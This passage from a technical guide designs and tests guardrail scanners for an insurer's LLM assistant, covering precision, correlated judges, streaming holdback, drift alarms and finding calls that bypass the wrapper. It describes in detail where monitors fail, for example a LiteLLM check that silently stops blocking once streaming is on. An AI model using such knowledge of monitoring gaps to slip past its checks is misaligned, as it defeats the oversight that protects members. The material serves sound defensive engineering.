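The top line is the share of all answers that are bad and flagged. The bottom line adds the acceptable answers that the scanner flags by mistake. With invented scanner figures, a day of the insurer's 100,000 answers looks like this:

| | Unsupported claims | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 0.01% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
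| Bad answers caught | 1,600 | 9 |
| Bad answers missed | 400 | 1 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 4,900 | About 500 |
| Precision | About 25% | About 2% |

The toxicity scanner is better on both measures, but its flags are much less reliable because only ten answers a day are toxic. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only nine acceptable answers a day, or one in every 11,000.

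People can't read all these flags. At three minutes each, the 6,500 flags for unsupported claims would take 325 hours a day, which is six hours of reading for each of 54 reviewers, seven days a week. At an assumed $40 an hour, the reviewers would cost $13,000 a day, more than 20 times the $600 that the answers would cost at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices.

### Adding a second check

A second scanner can recheck only the flagged answers. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones:

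| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 325 hours |
| Both checks, with independent mistakes | 1,440 | 490 | 75% | 97 hours |
| Both checks, if the second copies half of the first one's false flags | 1,440 | 2,695 | 35% | 207 hours |

*Agentic Security* (2026) explains the gain with likelihood ratios. A check's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it flags a bad answer than an acceptable one. The ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16 for the first check and 90 ÷ 10 = 9 for the second. If the checks' mistakes are independent, the ratios multiply to 144. The insurer starts with one bad answer for every 49 acceptable ones, so the odds that an answer flagged by both checks is bad are 144 to 49, or about three to one.

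The second check can be slow and expensive because it runs on only 6.5% of the answers. RT4CHART's claim-by-claim method, at about a cent an answer, would cost $1,040 a day if it ran on every answer, compared with $68 for the flagged ones. But adding the second check lowers overall recall from 80% to 72%, because it wrongly clears 160 bad answers and can't recover the 400 that the first check missed.

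For toxic text, a second check of the same quality would leave about 8 true flags and 50 false ones. Precision would still be only 14%, but one person could read all the flagged text in three hours.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

With two language models, the insurer would probably get results closer to the last row of the table. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities. The models graded essays, chat replies and other texts that people had already rated. When Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the mistakes had been independent.

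The 96% figure comes from Jev's most confident mistakes on a different task, so it is probably near the worst case. But at that rate, the second check would remove only about 200 of the 4,900 false flags and would also discard 160 true ones.

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to a groundedness check. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap most between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so a bigger model from the same developer is a weak second check.

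*Agentic Security* recommends a second check that differs from the first in an important way, such as by using a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. For the insurer, code that compares every percentage and dollar amount with a table of plan benefits would be a good choice. It costs little to run and won't repeat a language model's misreading of a sentence, but it can't help with flags that don't involve a figure.

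### Letting a cheap check clear most answers

The same two-stage design can save money on scanning. A cheap check scans every answer and clears most of them, and an expensive check scans the rest. By the rule in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), the cheap check saves money if the share of answers it clears is larger than its cost divided by the expensive check's cost. If the cheap check costs a hundredth as much, it only has to clear more than 1% of answers.

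Cost is therefore rarely the obstacle, but low recall can be. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put a small language model in front of a slower set of checks on security logs. The median delay fell from about 14 seconds to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell from 94.5% to 58% because the small model cleared many bad items, which then skipped the full checks. When the full checks were also run on everything the small model had cleared, recall recovered but the time saving disappeared.

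Cheap first stages can work better than this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which a probe and a language model together did almost as well as the language model alone and cost little more than the probe alone. But the insurer can't run a probe on a hosted model.

A gentler version sends on only the uncertain cases. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used Jev to score 970 prompts for harm. Their tiered gate blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, it let the model answer and then checked the answer, which happened for 8.1% of prompts. They compared this gate with a single threshold:

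| Gate | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 0.5 | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiered, 0.3 and 0.9 | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Single threshold of 0.765 | 4.0% | 4.6% |

The tiered gate refused far fewer safe prompts than the first single threshold, but raising that threshold worked slightly better than adding tiers. Tuning the tiered gate as well gave it a small lead, but not on prompts held back from the tuning. The insurer should therefore tune one threshold before building a second tier.

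Reviewers cost far more than either kind of scanner. At Jev's price of $0.042 per million tokens, scanning the insurer's 180 million daily tokens would cost about $7.60. A three-minute review of one flag costs $2, so reviewing four flags costs more than a day's scanning. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of screening web traffic, generalizes this comparison. If the second stage examines 5% of acceptable traffic, it becomes the larger expense once one examination costs more than 20 first-stage checks. A human review costs as much as about 26,000 first-stage checks.

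### Choosing the threshold by the cost of each mistake

A precision of 25% may be too low for one action and plenty for another. If acting on an acceptable answer costs c, and catching a bad one saves m, the action pays when

precision > c ÷ (c + m)

Suppose the wrapper replaces each flagged answer with the relevant plan passages. Replacing an acceptable answer might cost $2 on average, because some members will phone. An unsupported claim that gets through might cost $38 on average, since most do no harm but a few lead to bills of thousands of dollars. The minimum precision is 2 ÷ (2 + 38), or 5%, so replacing flagged answers is worthwhile even though three flags in four are wrong. If the wrapper gave members only a phone number and each call cost $10, the minimum would be about 21%.

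When the insurer considers a lower threshold, it should apply this test to the extra flags, not to the average. Here are three invented settings for the same scanner:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision overall | Precision of the added flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 1% | 51% | – |
| 0.7 | 80% | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 15% | 11% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 keeps overall precision above the 5% minimum. But it adds 9,800 false flags to catch only 200 more bad answers, so the insurer should stop at 0.7.

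By the same figures, a second check isn't worth having if it repeats half of the first check's false flags. It spares 2,205 acceptable answers, worth $4,410 a day, but lets through 160 more bad ones at a cost of $6,080.

### What the wrapper does with a flagged answer

| What the scanner found | Action | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| A figure that conflicts with the plan | Regenerate once, with the correct plan line in the request | The corrected answer, a few seconds later |
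| An unsupported claim about coverage | Block, and show the plan passages | "I couldn't confirm an answer from your plan. These sections may help, or you can call us." |
| The same, but an independent second check clears it | Log only | The original answer |
| An unsupported remark that doesn't affect coverage | Remove the remark and scan again | The rest of the answer |
| Toxic text in an answer | Block, and send to a person the same day | "Sorry, I couldn't write a suitable answer. You can call us." |
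| Signs of self-harm in a member's message | Send to a person at once, without blocking the conversation | The number of a crisis line and an offer to connect to a nurse |
| A date in the marketing tool that no source supports | Show a warning | "Check this year before you publish." |

Regenerating helps with random slips, but each retry is another chance for a bad answer to get past the scanner. Suppose the model gets a question wrong every time, and the scanner has an 80% chance of catching each attempt. A bad answer then reaches the member 20% of the time with no retries, 36% with one and 67% with four. One retry is enough, and the new request should include the plan line that the first answer contradicted.

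Removing a sentence can create an error. Suppose the model writes, "Your plan covers a second MRI. It needs approval first." If the second sentence is wrongly flagged and deleted, the customer won't be told that the MRI needs approval. The insurer should never delete a sentence that contains a condition, a limit or an exception.

Warnings suit employees better than members. A marketing writer can check a date before printing a brochure, but a member asked the assistant because she didn't know the answer. If three in four warnings are wrong, she will also learn to ignore them.

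The message should not blame the member. "Your question violated our policy" would be false if the fault was in the model's answer.

### Holding or streaming the answer

At 100 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes three seconds to write. The table counts from the model's first token, assumes 20-token sentences and allows 60 milliseconds for each scan:

| Approach | First text appears after | Full answer appears after | Can the wrapper stop a bad answer? |
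|---|---|---|---|
| Stream it, scan at the end | Almost no time | 3 s | No, it can only retract it |
| Hold one sentence at a time | 0.26 s | 3.06 s | Yes, from the flagged sentence onwards |
| Hold the whole answer | 3.06 s | 3.06 s | Yes |

Retraction is the weakest option. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guide, which warns that "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger", and notes that this is long enough for someone to read a phone number or act on a wrong medical claim. A member may screenshot "Yes, it's covered" before it disappears.

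In LiteLLM, the behaviour depends on the kind of check and a few settings:

| Check or setting | What happens to a streamed answer |
|---|---|
| Some built-in checks, such as Bedrock's, by default | LiteLLM holds everything until the full answer passes |
| The same, with `streaming_buffer_until_moderated: false` and `streaming_end_of_stream_only: true` | The user gets the answer at once, and the check only logs |
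| Ordinary custom check in `post_call` mode | The same: it only logs |
| Custom check that sets `stream_holdback_chars` | LiteLLM withholds that many characters from the end of the text so far |
| Custom code in `async_post_call_streaming_iterator_hook` | The code receives each piece as it arrives and can hold or drop it |

The problem in the third row is easy to miss in testing. According to LiteLLM, the same `post_call` check can block an answer when streaming is off. A developer who tests it that way will see it block a bad answer, then lose that protection without any error after turning on streaming.

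Other products hold back only part of the answer at a time. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) explains that Bedrock by default buffers and scans one or more pieces before it releases them. The example in NVIDIA's *output rail streaming*, a page about its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, scans 200 new tokens at a time and includes the previous 50 for context. With those settings, the insurer's typical answer would arrive in two parts, the first after about two seconds and the second after about three.

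*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) held back output in chunks of about ten tokens and scanned each chunk in 36 ms. Pausing the model for every scan added 576 ms to a 160-token answer. Letting the model keep writing during the scans cut the added delay to 36 ms at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because the user waited only for the last scan. These figures come from a simulation that replayed stored answers.

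SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. Each additional scan adds another chance of a false flag. If each of 15 scans had an independent 0.5% chance of one, about 7% of acceptable answers would be flagged at least once. Scanning by sentence also works poorly for coverage questions, because "Your plan covers a second MRI" looks like a false promise until the next sentence adds the condition.

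Some scanners score every token. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) flags an answer after one very high score (0.975) or two fairly high scores in a row (0.70 each). The paper reports a time of 0.37 ms per token when scanning 64 answers at once, but this is each answer's share of a step that takes 23.7 ms. A model writing 100 tokens a second produces one every 10 ms, so the scanner would fall behind unless it handled several tokens per step. At one token per step, it would need about seven seconds to scan a 300-token answer.

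Holding the whole answer is the best choice for the member-help assistant because it lets the groundedness check run on the complete text. The three-second wait is short compared with the nearly one minute a member needs to read 225 words, and the screen can show "Checking your plan" in the meantime. The marketing tool can stream its drafts and add warnings at the end.

### How long the checks take

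Published delays for checks range from milliseconds to many seconds, depending mostly on how many model calls a check makes and how much text each call produces.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard model that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. Half its checks finished within 19 to 25 ms, depending on the load, and 90% finished within about 60 ms, not counting network time. The model writes a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is the same on every call, so the server can reuse most of the work. The insurer could reuse less of this work on a groundedness check, because the plan passages change with each question. Uber ruled out models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs because they couldn't reliably meet its limit of 100 ms.

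Dantuluri and Sundi report that a full guard-model check takes about 190 ms in their company's product. Their permission check takes 2.6 microseconds, so the insurer would save almost no time by skipping permission rules.

Koutidis and colleagues measured the 14-second median on a proxy that turned one model call into three: one to check the input, one to answer and one to check the answer. The calls had to run in order, on a single desktop-class machine with a 14-billion-parameter model. A hosted service would be faster, but the three calls would still have to run in order. They suggest replacing the separate checks with one classifier that returns both verdicts. If the insurer uses a slow second check, only the 6.5% of members with flagged answers have to wait for it.

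### Blocking too much

With a false positive rate of 5%, a member who asks ten acceptable questions has a 40% chance of losing at least one good answer. The combined rate grows as teams add scanners. Five independent scanners that each flag 1% of acceptable answers will together flag almost 5%.

Uber's tests show how easily a check can reject legitimate requests. The smallest model Pal and colleagues tried approved only 49% to 67% of them, while the one they chose approved at least 99%. In a separate benchmark, their best setup used a list of permitted subjects and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. Adding a list of forbidden subjects raised that to 8.2% and lowered overall accuracy. They report wrongly blocking fewer than 1% in production.

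The insurer should set a limit on false flags for each scanner before that scanner goes live, and count the total across all scanners. It should also let members report a replaced answer as unhelpful, because a member who gives up and closes the app leaves no complaint.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Human review fails differently, because reviewers can clear flags without reading them. If only 2% of toxicity flags are right, a reviewer who clears every one will be correct 98% of the time, and no accuracy report will expose the problem. Koutidis and colleagues cite field studies of security teams in which the main burden was the time analysts spent on alerts that were mostly false. Those studies are good evidence of overload but weaker evidence that tired reviewers clear true alarms, though the incentive to do so is plain.

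The insurer can test reviewers by mixing known bad answers into each one's queue, perhaps one in every 20, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The audit log can also reveal rushed reviews, since nobody can compare a 225-word answer with the plan in five seconds. Reviewers should give their verdict before seeing the scanner's score, so that they don't simply agree with it.

Producing fewer, more accurate flags helps most. Reviewing a flag after the wrapper has replaced the answer does little for that member, so nobody needs to read all 6,500. Nurses could read every toxicity flag that remains after the second check, plus a random 100 of the unsupported-claim flags. At three minutes each, that is about eight hours of work a day instead of 350.

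## Testing the wrapper before launch and while it runs

Nurses who read only flagged answers will never find the bad answers the scanner passed. The scanner figures used so far for the insurer were also invented, so the insurer has to measure its own. Before launch, it can test the rules, then the scanners, then the whole wrapper with parts switched off.

### Testing the rules

This unit test (an automatic check of one small piece of code), written in Rego, confirms that the health-data rule denies a call from an application that nobody registered:

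```rego
package insurer.precall_test
import rego.v1
import data.insurer.precall

test_unregistered_application if {
    precall.decision == {"allow": false, "reason": "FACTS_MISSING"}
        with input as {"agreement_in_force": true}
}
```

The insurer needs at least one test for each reason code, plus some with misspelt field names or the text "false" in place of the value `false`. To check the tests, an engineer can delete a line from the rule and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, none of them checks that line. When a rule produces a wrong decision in production, an engineer can use the facts in its audit record to write a new test.

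### Building a labelled test set

A labelled test set is a collection of answers that people have marked as good or bad. The insurer should build the set from its own members' questions. Before launch, it can take these questions from call-centre records and run them through the assistant.

Test sets that developers write themselves are weaker evidence. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that a guardrail achieved 73.3% precision and 68.8% recall on a small set of this kind, and that its performance on real traffic is unknown. The team also planned to add human reviewers' decisions to the test set but never built that part.

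A random sample usually contains too few bad answers to measure recall precisely. At a 2% base rate, 1,000 answers include about 20 bad ones. If the scanner catches 16 of 20, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably consistent with the result) runs from 56% to 94%. If it caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

The insurer therefore needs a random set of answers to measure the base rate and false positives, and a separate set of about 200 bad answers to measure recall. Staff can make bad answers by changing "80%" to "90%" or deleting the sentence about approval. Real errors may be harder to catch, so staff should swap them in for the invented ones as reviewers find them.

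The insurer should also hold back part of each set until it has chosen its thresholds. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 language-model judges that check answers from MagicSchool's AI products for schools. The team tuned and tested the judges on the same 2,482 invented cases, so the judges may do worse on new ones.

### Measuring each language and group

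If one bad answer in ten is in Spanish, an overall recall of 80% could mean 84% in English and 44% in Spanish. A test set of 200 bad answers with the same mix would have only 20 in Spanish, too few to measure the difference well. Each language therefore needs its own set of about 200 bad answers.

For other groups, staff can write pairs of answers that differ in one detail, such as "your wife" and "your husband", and check that the scanner treats both alike. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't analyse errors by demographic group, but they note that two of their judges, which assess reading level and writing style, might disadvantage people learning English.

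### Breaking each part on purpose

A failure drill checks that the wrapper fails in the way its designers chose:

| What the team does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stops the policy engine | The gateway rejects every call |
| Stops the groundedness scanner | Members get plan passages and a phone number |
| Stops the toxicity scanner | Answers go out, and the wrapper scans them later |
| Sends one prompt that makes a scanner time out | The wrapper treats that prompt as flagged |
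| Disconnects the audit store | Records go to a local disk, and the assistant stops before the disk fills |
| Loads a broken rule file | The gateway keeps the last good version |
| Has a mock provider return a refusal with HTTP status 200 | The wrapper counts a refusal |

The team should also check that each drill leaves a correct audit record and alerts the person on duty. It should test slow failures too, because a scanner that takes 40 seconds to reply can tie up connections until the whole gateway stalls, whereas requests to a stopped scanner usually fail at once.

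The drill should include the call centre. If the groundedness scanner fails for an hour and 10% of members call, staff will get about 417 extra calls.

### Finding calls that bypass the wrapper

Once the assistant is live, comparing the wrapper's log with the provider's usage figures can also show where missing calls came from. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* groups tokens by API key, model and workspace, usually within five minutes of a call. Here is an invented day on the insurer's Anthropic account:

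| Source | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the gateway's key | 150.0 million | 30.00 million |
| Anthropic: an old test key | 4.2 million | 0.84 million |
| Anthropic: no key | 0.3 million | 0.06 million |
| Anthropic's total | 154.5 million | 30.90 million |
| Wrapper's log | 149.4 million | 29.88 million |
| Gap | 5.1 million | 1.02 million |

The old key accounts for most of the gap. The assistant usually uses 1,500 input tokens a call, so someone has made about 2,800 calls without the wrapper. The insurer should find out who before revoking the key. The calls with no key came from the playground, a page in Anthropic's console where staff can try out prompts. The remaining 0.6 million input tokens went through the gateway but are missing from its log, which suggests about 400 lost records. Interrupted answers can cause a similar gap if their token counts never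 reached the wrapper, so the insurer should count these answers separately.

Several differences in bookkeeping can produce a false gap:

- **Time zones.** OpenAI's *Exporting monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard* explains that the dashboard uses UTC, so a log that starts each day at midnight in Chicago covers different hours.
- **Cached text.** As in the audit log, the insurer has to add up Anthropic's separate input counts.
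- **Other services.** OpenAI's *Usage* lists separate reports for embeddings and moderation. Anthropic's usage report leaves out code execution, which appears only in its cost report.
- **Invoices.** Since April 2026, OpenAI's invoices to Enterprise customers no longer break down API costs, so the finance team has to export the details. OpenAI also warns that usage and cost figures may differ slightly.

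This comparison covers only accounts that the insurer knows about, so it misses an employee who pastes a member's question into a personal account. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts raised this problem at workshops run by NIST, the US standards agency. The egress rule can block some of this use on the company network, but not on an employee's own phone.

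### Estimating what the scanner misses

To estimate how many bad answers get through, people have to read a random sample of the answers that the scanner passed. The insurer's scanner passes 93,500 of 100,000 answers a day. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of these and find 13 with an unsupported claim:

13 ÷ 3,000 = 0.43%

0.43% × 93,500 = about 405 missed answers a day

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23% to 0.74%, or about 215 to 690 answers a day. If the scanner also catches 1,600 bad answers a day, its recall is about 80%, but could plausibly be from 70% to 88%. Nurses read only a sample of the flags, so the 1,600 is also an estimate and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

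Reading 3,000 answers at three minutes each takes 150 hours. Reviewers could spread this over a month by reading 100 a day, but they would be slow to notice a sudden change.

If a random sample of n answers contains no bad ones, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate of bad answers is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. This is because the chance of finding none when the true rate is p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

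This limit is too loose to be useful for toxic text. If reviewers find no toxic text in 3,000 answers, the rate is probably below 0.1%, but that would still allow almost 100 toxic answers a day. The insurer's assistant produces about ten a day, and the scanner misses one. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 passed answers is toxic, reviewers would have to read 300,000 without finding a toxic one, which would take 15,000 hours.

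The insurer therefore needs seeded items, which are toxic answers that staff write and send through the wrapper from a mock provider, using a test account so that no member reads them. If the scanner catches 270 of 300, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. Reviewers can then estimate how many toxic answers the assistant produces by dividing the number they confirm among the flagged answers by the recall. If they confirm nine a day, the assistant probably produces about 10 a day (9 ÷ 0.9). This works only if the seeded items resemble the toxic answers that the assistant produces.

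MagicSchool's team tested its judges on 570 seeded cases because serious failures were too rare in its live traffic to measure. The judges caught every case, but some judges were tested on very few. For a judge that caught 12 out of 12, the true recall could still be as low as 73.5%, compared with a lower limit of 95.4% for 79 out of 79. Commercial models refused to write realistic cases about self-harm and abuse, so the team wrote those itself with help from another model, and the insurer may have to do the same.

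### Retesting after a change

The insurer should rerun its labelled sets whenever the provider changes the model, a scanner is updated or the plan documents change. Rohlfs and colleagues report that when a vendor upgraded the model behind one of their judges, the share of answers passing its factual-accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The answers hadn't become worse, but the team spent considerable time confirming that.

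When the model or prompt changes, someone has to generate and label new answers, because rescoring old ones tests only the scanner. Old labels can also become wrong when the plan changes. "The plan pays 80%" may be correct for a medical scan in December and wrong for one in January, so each test item needs the dates for which its label is valid.

When a scanner is updated, engineers should compare the old and new versions' individual verdicts as well as their totals. If the new version catches ten errors that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one caught, recall stays the same. But the new misses may all concern out-of-network care and cost members more. Running the new version in shadow mode on live traffic can reveal further differences.

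### Setting a drift alarm

Some changes, such as the retraining of a moderation tool, can come without notice. A drift alarm goes off when a regularly measured figure leaves its usual range. Suppose the scanner for unsupported claims flags 6.5% of answers on an average Monday, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points from one Monday to the next. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below 5.6% or above 7.4%.

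If the share of answers with unsupported claims doubled to 4%, the flag rate would rise to 8% and trigger the alarm. If the share rose only to 2.5%, there would be 500 more bad answers a day, but the flag rate would reach only 6.9%, too low to trigger the alarm. If toxic text doubled, the number of flags would rise from about 509 to 518, an increase much smaller than the normal variation from chance.

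Pal and colleagues, who describe Uber's guard model, warn that allow and block rates can't measure false positives or misses without labelled examples. An alarm is a reason to investigate, and several things can set it off:

| What changed | What the team would find |
|---|---|
| The scanner | Scores on stored answers have changed too |
| The provider's model | Stored answers score the same, but new answers to a fixed list of questions don't |
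| A plan document | The extra flags share a document ID |
| Members' questions, for example during open enrolment | The flag rate within each topic is steady, but the mix of topics has changed |
| The scanner's reliability | Timeouts have risen and flags have fallen |
| One person's behaviour | The extra flags share a member code |

### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model recheck 140,000 failures that their judges had reported over six months, and it didn't confirm 94% of them. The second model could have been wrong, but a check of flags on the invented cases also found that only 24 of 4,002 were correct.

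The team chose a model for each judge separately and rewrote many of the instructions so that borderline cases passed. It also ran most judges several times on each answer and flagged only the answers that failed every time. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were correct, so the judges found more real faults with far fewer flags. The two checks used different methods, and the study doesn't show how much each change contributed.

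These judges review answers after users have received them. Rohlfs and colleagues say that requiring every run to fail an answer would be inappropriate for front-line moderation, because one lenient run is enough to let a bad answer through. The insurer could use this method to choose which flags its nurses read, but not which answers to block.

### Tracing complaints back to records

Each month, an auditor should pick 20 complaints at random and look for the matching log records. The sample should come from complaints because a sample from the log can't reveal calls that were never logged. If all 20 have complete records, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15%, at about 95% confidence, on the share of complaints with incomplete records. After a year with no failures in 240 complaints, the limit falls to about 1.3%.

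The insurer should also ask someone who didn't build the wrapper to reconstruct one decision without help. For the member's complaint about her second MRI, that person would:

1. Find the record from her member code and the date.
2. Get permission to decrypt the text, and check it against its hash and the timestamped root.
3. Load policy version `precall-118` and confirm that the saved facts produce `AGREEMENT_IN_FORCE`.
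4. Open the versions of the plan documents that the record lists.
5. Compare the scanner's score of 0.91 with its threshold of 0.70, and read the text that the member was shown.

Whenever the outsider has to ask an engineer what a field means or where a file is, the team has found something to fix. The test should sometimes use a record several years old, because old encryption keys and documents are the most likely to be missing.

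### What NIST and ISO ask for

NIST published its generative AI profile, a voluntary list of suggested actions, in July 2024. It remains the current version, although NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that the broader framework behind it is being revised. Many of the profile's suggestions correspond to the insurer's tests:

| What the profile suggests | The insurer's test |
|---|---|
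| Monitor deployed systems for confabulation (hallucination), and evaluate whether the monitoring works | Samples of passed answers |
| Monitor other companies' AI systems continuously | Usage comparisons and drift alarms |
| Check whether outputs are fair to different groups | Separate test sets and paired answers |
| Test fallbacks, which may include manual work | Failure drills that involve the call centre |
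| Record errors and near misses | Complaint tracing and reviewers' findings |

The profile sets no sample sizes or acceptable error rates for these actions. It also suggests labelling a sample of traffic by hand to measure how often a system produces denigrating content, but the insurer would learn little from this if only one answer in 10,000 were toxic. More precise guidance may take a while. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

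ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. Cyberday, a compliance software company, summarises clause 9.1 as requiring an organisation to decide what it will measure, how and how often, and to keep the results. A separate control, quoted by Aviso Consultancy, calls for automatic event logs, which can help show whether a system is working as intended or operating outside its intended conditions.

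Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard's auditable requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, concern the management system, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A certificate therefore doesn't show how accurate a vendor's scanner is. One certified vendor's scanner could catch 90% of unsupported claims while another's catches 40%. The insurer should ask each vendor which products and offices its certificate covers, then test the scanner on the insurer's own labelled answers.
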